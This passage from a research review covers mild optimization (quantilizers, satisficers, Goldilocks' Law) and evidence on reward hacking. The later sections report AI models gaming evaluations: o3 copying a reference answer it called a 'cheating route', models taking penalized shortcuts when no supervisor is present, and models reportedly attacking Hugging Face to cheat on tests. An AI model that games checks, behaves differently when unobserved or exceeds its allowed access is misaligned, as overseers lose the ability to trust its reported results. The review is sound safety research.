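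Taylor's bound assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey extended it to proxies that may underrate actions by a limited amount, but the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the proxy overrates the top-ranked tenth of actions by 1.1 points and underrates the rest by 0.1. Under the base distribution, it overrates actions by only 0.02 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from the top tenth, so the proxy overrates its actions by 1.1, not the 0.2 that Taylor's bound would allow. If the proxy may underrate actions by any amount but can overrate them only up to a limit, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation of the base distribution. If it can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

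### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three standard simulated tasks, giving the agent a flawed proxy in each.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the full optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
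| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey used human play as the base distribution, and each quantilizer was a network that copied the top-scoring fraction of that play. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy. The experiment used five random seeds.

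Quantilizers earned more true reward than the full optimizer in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation, but those with larger q were not substantially better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is more favourable than these results.

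Since imitation beat the quantilizers in two tasks, it must have beaten the optimizer there too. The advantage over the optimizer in those tasks seems to come from copying people, with no added benefit from selecting the top demonstrations. Only the Hopper task gives evidence that selection helps. In its human demonstrations, leaning forward correlated with good performance, so the demonstrations with the most lean were also better than average. The quantilizer's win in Hopper also came at a setting outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 that Carey's methods section lists.

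The pattern across tasks was the reverse of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the bound applies, because its penalty can only lower the true reward, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that, unlike in the theory, the agent has only a sample of the base, and the network copies the selected demonstrations imperfectly. At q = 0.01, Hopper still has about 38 demonstrations to copy, but Mountain Car has only nine and Video Pinball even fewer. A sweep over q should therefore include a control that imitates an equally small random subset of the demonstrations, to separate the effect of stricter selection from the effect of having less data.

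### How common the corrupt states are

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked when a mild optimizer does well if some states, which they call corrupt, show the wrong reward. In one of their examples, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stays in the shower. They proved that with no limit on which states may be corrupt, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible.

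Their mild agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in the one it picked. They call it a quantilizer, but by the definitions above it is a satisficer that chooses at random, because δ is a minimum reward rather than a top fraction of states.

The agent does well if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most a share ε of states is corrupt, and for every δ at least a share 1 − δ of states has a true reward above δ. At worst, a fraction ε/(1 − δ) of the states above the bar is corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

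δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best bar is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with a perfect agent. If 4% are corrupt, the bar drops to 0.8 and the possible loss rises to 0.36. A reward maximizer in equally favourable conditions can lose almost everything, because it may settle on a corrupt state and never leave.

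Whether randomness helps an agent depends on whether it chooses randomly among actions or among states. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with one good state and one corrupt state, in which every action except one leads to the corrupt state. An agent that picks actions with some randomness spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, however random it is, but an agent that picks randomly between the two states ends up in the good one half the time.

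They also ran a small gridworld simulation. Goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which nearly always takes the best-looking action | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which takes better-looking actions more often | 0.657 | 0.111 |
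| Random choice above δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Random choice above δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Random choice above δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The true reward of the random-choice agents varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. You would expect this spread if the agent settled on the corrupt tile in 15% to 26% of runs, making those runs worthless, and on a goal tile in the rest, with good results. The average reward doesn't show this split.

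The three values of δ don't test different optimization strengths. No tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles, and the differences in their results are probably due to chance. A threshold of 0.95 would allow only the corrupt tile, and true reward would drop to zero. The longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set δ for itself.

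### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove Goldilocks' Law, which seems to guarantee that a good optimization strength exists. Their baseline is the best average performance of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the true reward, such as a randomly initialized network. The mild optimizer starts from a uniform mixture of the best such policies and uses the Boltzmann form, with λ as the optimization strength. The theorem covers finite sets of policies and outcomes, and requires that some of these baseline policies sometimes turn out better than others. Under those conditions, however tight the limit on how much information a proxy may carry about the true reward, *some* proxy within that limit and *some* λ above zero beat the baseline on average.

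The proof constructs the proxy by shrinking the true reward by a factor η and adding independent random noise. It then shows that at λ = 0 the slope of expected true reward is

η × (the average variance in true reward among the baseline policies).

This is above zero, so a small enough amount of optimization helps.

A designer can't use the theorem to choose λ, because it gives no value for λ and no minimum size for the gain, and it applies to the proxy in the proof, not the designer's own. Suppose there are two policies, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, expected true reward starts at 0.5 and rises to only 0.528 under full optimization. The theorem holds, but the gain is negligible, and there is no turning point to avoid. The abstract's statement that the right limit "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger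 than the theorem.

The prediction of catastrophe at high optimization strength comes from a separate theorem, which assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other outcome, however similar. The designer would have to give the agent a long list of safe outcomes, because most of them would turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out generalization. They argue that the designer would still need to supply an impractical amount of information in a second version of the theorem, where the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. Goldilocks' Law doesn't need the independence assumption. A designer whose proxy generalizes well might therefore have a much wider range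 of safe optimization strengths than the paper suggests, but neither theorem measures that range.

### Choosing a strength when the turning point is unknown

Taylor's bound suggests a procedure that doesn't require knowing where true reward peaks.

1. Fix the base distribution and draw a random sample from it. Have someone who doesn't rely on the proxy estimate how far the proxy overrates each behaviour in the sample.
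2. Turn this into a pessimistic estimate of the base's average hidden cost, such as a 95% upper limit.
3. Decide how much average hidden cost is acceptable and divide it by the pessimistic estimate. The result is the largest permissible n, and its inverse is the smallest permissible q.
4. Check that the expected gain in proxy reward is larger than the hidden cost allowed. If it isn't, use the base without optimizing.
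5. Start low and increase the strength in steps, auditing some of the selected behaviours each time. Go back a step if their audited true reward falls.

The last step needs evidence separate from the proxy. As Wahi notes, true reward may start to fall before the proxy stops improving, so waiting for the proxy to level off does not guard against this.

In the best-of-n sweep with the rare exploit, for example, one output in a thousand is an exploit worth −3, and true reward peaks at 2.01 near n = 70, but the designer knows neither fact. An audit of 3,000 outputs would typically find about three exploits, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.26% on their frequency. Getting an exploit instead of a good output lowers true reward by about 5 points, so a pessimistic estimate of the average loss under the base distribution is 0.013. If the designer accepts an average loss of 0.2, n can be at most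 15. Expected true reward at n = 15 is 1.67, about five-sixths of the peak.

The size of the audit limits how much optimization the designer can justify. If an audit of 100 outputs finds no exploits, exploits could still make up nearly 3% of the base. The designer can then justify only n = 1, which means no selection.

It makes sense to err on the low side, because overshooting the peak usually costs more than stopping short of it. In the same example:

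| n | Compared with the peak | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A tenth | 1.32 |
| 18 | A quarter | 1.73 |
| 35 | Half | 1.93 |
| 70 | At the peak | 2.01 |
| 140 | Twice | 1.89 |
| 280 | Four times | 1.42 |
| 700 | Ten times | 0.05 |

The procedure relies on a known limit to how much harm an exploit can do. If one behaviour in a million causes a disaster that loses ten million points, the base's average hidden loss is 10 points, and an audit of a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss the disaster. The designer then needs some other reason to trust the base, such as a long record of people behaving that way without disaster.

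### The base may already contain the exploit

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the base is a language model, it may already be able to produce many exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions. It concludes that foundation models, which learn from large amounts of human-generated data, often give an optimizer more sophisticated tools for exploits.

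A common exploit is easy to find, since one that makes up 5% of the base has a 95% chance of appearing in 60 audited samples. The designer can then filter it out before optimizing, which makes each remaining behaviour only about 1.05 times as likely. Wahi also observes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on drifting from the base. If an exploit is too rare to find, the bound still limits how often the agent will use it.

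Neither reply covers an exploit that is common but that the auditors mistake for good work. The estimate of hidden harm would then be too low, and the procedure would allow too much optimization. Human demonstrations are a safer base if the demonstrators know what the designer wants, and they are sometimes quick to collect, as with Carey's Hopper data, which took about four hours of play. But good demonstrations don't exist for tasks that nobody can do well.

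### Safe settings may be too weak

Shah and colleagues expect limited optimization to reduce performance significantly and doubt that it would be worth it. The size of the loss depends on how good the base is. Selecting from the top 10% of a normal distribution gives about two-thirds of the improvement of selecting from the top 1%. If the base sometimes does what the designer wants, a mild setting captures most of the benefit.

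If the base produces a useful result only once in a million tries, mild optimization is close to useless. A quantilizer would need q of about one in a million to find that result reliably, and the bound would then allow about a million times the base's hidden harm. Marklund and colleagues see the same conflict between safety and usefulness in any limit on capability, and call for ways to reduce risk without limiting capability. They suggest, for example, that the designer keep updating the proxy as the agent works.

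A designer can also improve the base, for example by training a model on behaviours that passed a careful audit, and then audit the new base to estimate its hidden cost. Repeating this can improve the agent without a very small q, but each round requires more auditing. A designer in a hurry may find it easier to lower q slightly, especially because a higher proxy score will make the change look like an improvement.

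### Repeated mild choices can add up

The bound applies to one choice, and an agent that makes many choices can far exceed it. Suppose the two-goal robot quantilizes at every step instead of choosing a whole plan, and ranks its four actions by the most proxy reward each can still lead to. With q = 0.25, only the top action is left at each step, so the robot takes the exploit in every run. Over six steps, that makes the exploit 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely as under the base. If the robot applied the same q once to whole plans, it would take the exploit in 0.1% of runs.

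The straightforward remedy is to quantilize once, over complete plans or policies. A policy can specify how to react to events, so the agent doesn't have to commit to a fixed list of actions. But the agent has to generate and evaluate many complete policies, which may take a lot of compute for long tasks.

Alternatively, the designer can set a limit for the whole plan and divide it among the steps. To keep every six-step plan within ten times its base probability, each step needs q = 0.1^(1/6), or about 0.68. For a 100-step task, q rises to about 0.977, so the agent can discard only the worst 2.3% of its options at each step, which leaves little room for improvement.

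Choosing separately at each step is less dangerous if the total hidden harm is just the sum of the harm from each step and no step affects what happens later. The total then stays within 1/q times the base's total, however many steps there are. But these assumptions rule out exploits like the robot's, which is a sequence of six individually harmless moves.

Repeated retraining compounds in the same way. If a designer draws four outputs, keeps the best, trains the model to produce outputs like it, and does this five times, a rare, top-ranked exploit can become up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start. An experimenter can measure this by estimating, after every round, how much more often the exploit appears than it did in the original base model.

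## Judging what the results say about trained AI systems

In the rare-exploit example, true reward peaked at about 70 samples. That number holds for one base distribution, one proxy and one selection method. It can inform a decision about a trained language model only if the model resembles the simulation in four ways.

| | In a typical simulation | In a trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Random moves, or a short list of outputs with known probabilities | Whatever earlier training has made likely, which differs from prompt to prompt |
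| Exploits | The experimenter plants one and knows how to reach it | Nobody knows how many there are or how easy they are to reach |
| Error in the proxy | Stays the same throughout the sweep | Changes when developers repair the proxy after noticing a hack |
| The setting | Often changes only how strictly the agent selects | Often changes the model's skill as well |

Repairing a proxy doesn't necessarily make it safe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. A sweep of optimization strength can't show this if the proxy is fixed.

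Hacking rates also vary widely with the exploits available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, and seven frontier agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long software projects, found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. The benchmarks used different definitions, so these rates are not precisely comparable. But *OWE-Bench* graded with a clean copy of the source and checking code, so tampering with the grader never raised a score, and only eight attempts of any kind earned a reward.

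An apparent threshold may likewise reflect where the opportunities to exploit occur. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates rose sharply when a task had five linked steps instead of four. In every task family, the fifth step was among those involving hidden data or a recomputed grade. The jump resembles the planner's switch at depth six, which happened because the exploit was six steps away.

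### Exploits the model already knows

A hard-coded planner can't use an exploit until its search finds it. The two-goal robot had to sample about 2,840 random plans to have an even chance of choosing its exploit. A language model has learned from text about tests, graders and ways to cheat them, so an exploit may be among the first things it tries.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) describes how earlier agents stumbled on exploits through random exploration, while recent models often reason about the evaluation and cheat on purpose. In one example from METR, an organization that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program for a graphics chip. It immediately wrote code that copied the reference answer, called this a "cheating route" in a comment, and needed only one correction to make the code run.

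If a model already tends to use an exploit, a sweep of optimization strength may have no rising part, as with Wahi's proxy B. A hard-coded maximizer uses an exploit as soon as it finds one that gives more reward, but a language model may find the same exploit, recognize that the designer wouldn't want it used, and do the task as intended. The threshold found in a simulation can therefore be too high or too low for a trained model.

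A gridworld also has a fixed list of actions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. An experimenter listing the ways to exploit a test would be unlikely to include that attack.

### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and had language models play them. The prompt showed the grid and the four possible moves but gave no goal or reward.

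In the Absent Supervisor world, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. A shortcut crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, in about half of the episodes. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. The gap of about 15 is consistent with a model that takes the shortcut every time, since the visible reward would omit the 30-point penalty in about half of the episodes.

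The models had no access to the reward, so they can't have been optimizing it on purpose. These results describe the base distribution, which already contained the exploit. In Boat Race, another simulated world, part of the problem was that the model hadn't been told the task. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. A reasoning version of the same model reached 48.4 without that instruction.

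Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. During training, each model played four episodes from the same starting point, and the method made the moves in the better episodes more likely. The table gives the average rewards for the two larger models.

| World and model size | Visible reward before | Hidden reward before | Visible reward after | Hidden reward after |
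|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | about 22 | about 0 |

The first row covers only two of three training runs because the third stalled, and the 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before they converged. Training opened a gap between visible and hidden reward, but hidden reward rose in every row, so the paper's statement that training "fails to improve" hidden performance doesn't fit these figures. They show an exploit that limits how much hidden reward improves, but no point at which it starts to fall.

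In Boat Race, the agent earns points for driving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models earned about 22 points by driving back and forth over a single arrow, while the reasoning model that completed laps earned 24. The visible reward is nearly the same for both behaviours, much as Osei's sensor gave nearly the same reading whether dirt was covered or removed, so stronger optimization would put little pressure on a model to replace the loop with laps.

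Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower at 14 billion parameters, but the rounded figures give about 15 points at both sizes. The larger model may have learned a more precise exploit, taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. A model that always took the shortcut would lose an average of 15 points to visible penalties and could average at most 35, but the larger model averaged about 40. This is an inference from rounded averages, and separate results for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show whether it is correct.

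Some of the failures were not caused by a flawed proxy. In Island Navigation, the visible and hidden rewards are the same, but the models with up to 7 billion parameters still learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode early, so they lost less reward than they would have by wandering around. The models had settled on the first behaviour that earned a relatively high reward, and neither crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes nor adding a bonus for randomness fixed this. Experimenters who train language models should therefore include a world with a correct reward as a control.

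### When training barely teaches hacking

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed whether the solution was genuine. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and tried many variations, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the difference between the two checkers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Some of that difference came from honest but buggy programs that the flawed checker let through.

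The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them without being told to.

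The two projects' results probably differ partly because the exploit turned up more often during training in one than in the other. If a model uses an exploit in 20% of its attempts, 59% of groups of four attempts will contain it. If it uses the exploit in 0.1% of attempts, only 0.4% of groups will, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. The exploit lay on the obvious route to the goal in the gridworlds, but in the coding problems a legitimate solution that passed the checker earned the same reward as a hack, so a model that could program well had little to gain by cheating.

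### Training and run-time search add up

Training on a proxy and selecting outputs by the same proxy at run time both shift behaviour towards high proxy reward. For the Boltzmann form, the strengths add. If training has the effect of k = 20 and selection then adds k = 15, the result is the same as applying k = 35 to the original base. At the railway junction where the chance of a crash starts at 1%, k = 15 alone raises it to 11%. After training equivalent to k = 20, the same run-time setting gives 50%.

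Best-of-n sampling with a low n can mislead because it can miss an exploit that training would make more common. Suppose an exploit ranks highest on the proxy and makes up one in 100,000 outputs of the original model. Best-of-8 would choose it about 0.008% of the time. If training raises its frequency to 1%, best-of-8 would choose it 7.7% of the time. Matching that rate with the original model would require an n of about 8,000. Wahi points out that a language model usually gives every possible output some probability, so what matters is whether a realistic number of samples would include the exploit.

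The designer has to measure optimization strength relative to the model before any training on the proxy. A heavily trained model isn't a mild optimizer just because it is run with best-of-n sampling at a small n or as a quantilizer with a large q. An audit of the original model is weak evidence about the trained one, so the designer should repeat the audit after training.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of training directly by comparing four open-weight models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploits rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks, which resembled some of the training, and 43% on other tasks. Part of the increase comes from greater skill, because some of the earlier models struggled with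 more complicated tasks and couldn't have exploited them.

### A reward that works for one agent

People usually choose a proxy by testing it on a particular agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how this goes wrong in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a small gridworld. The agent was supposed to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

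In 53% of cases, the reward failed to encode the task in at least one layout. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Most participants ranked the states by how good each one seemed and overlooked that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The errors were easy to miss, since 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners.

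In the study, 68% of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts had also overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the participant had tried and discarded did better by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin works out at only four extra steps without hunger per episode, so some cases may be minor.

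A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. They then changed the agents' discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward's rank at one setting barely predicted its rank at the other. The scores covered all of training, so they reflect how quickly agents learned as well as what they learned.

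The same problem arises when only optimization strength changes. Comparing the proxy from the rare-exploit example with a noisier one that has no exploits illustrates this. The noisier proxy and the true reward are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6.

| Proxy | True reward at n = 10 | True reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a rare exploit | 1.49 | −0.71 |
| Noisy, with no exploits | 0.92 | 1.94 |

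A designer who tested both proxies at n = 10 would choose the accurate one, even though it is much worse than the other at n = 1,000.

### A check against frontier models

Nishimura-Gasparian and Lindner's team also varied the reasoning budget of six frontier models from 2025. In one of the eight test settings, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low budget was 2,480 tokens and the high budget was 16,000.

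All six models exploited the tests more often with the high budget than with the low one, as the simulations would lead you to expect. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as with either budget. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that extra reasoning may help a model plan an exploit or lead it to reconsider one. A reasoning budget is therefore a poor measure of optimization strength, and two or three budgets are too few to locate a threshold.

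An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* comes closer to a sweep. Three frontier models spent up to 100 steps rewriting short programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program on its own, and the true measure was the speed of a full training job that used it. The proxy improved without any improvement in the true measure on 26.4% of tasks at step 10 and 57.8% at step 100. This fits the idea that longer search favours exploits. However, a task can count only once its proxy has improved, which becomes more likely with every step, and it can count even if the true measure hasn't fallen.

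One run from the main *SpecBench* experiments does show a collapse. A search for a C compiler had produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that looked up stored answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The rule for choosing programs hadn't changed, and the new program scored higher under it.

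There is no clear trend with model capability either. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, each with an exception for one family of models.

### What a sweep can support

A well-run sweep can support these claims:

- A particular optimizer, starting from a particular base, finds an exploit in this proxy.
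- Raising one setting lowered true reward in this world, provided that everything else stayed fixed.
- A proposed safeguard fails in at least one case.
- Making the exploit rarer or harder to reach moves the turning point in a certain direction.

It can't support these:

- Trained systems hack at the rate seen in the simulation.
- The best n, planning depth or stopping point in the simulation is safe for a model with a different base distribution.
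- A model is a mild optimizer because its run-time setting is low.
- A proxy that worked at every tested strength will work at a higher one.
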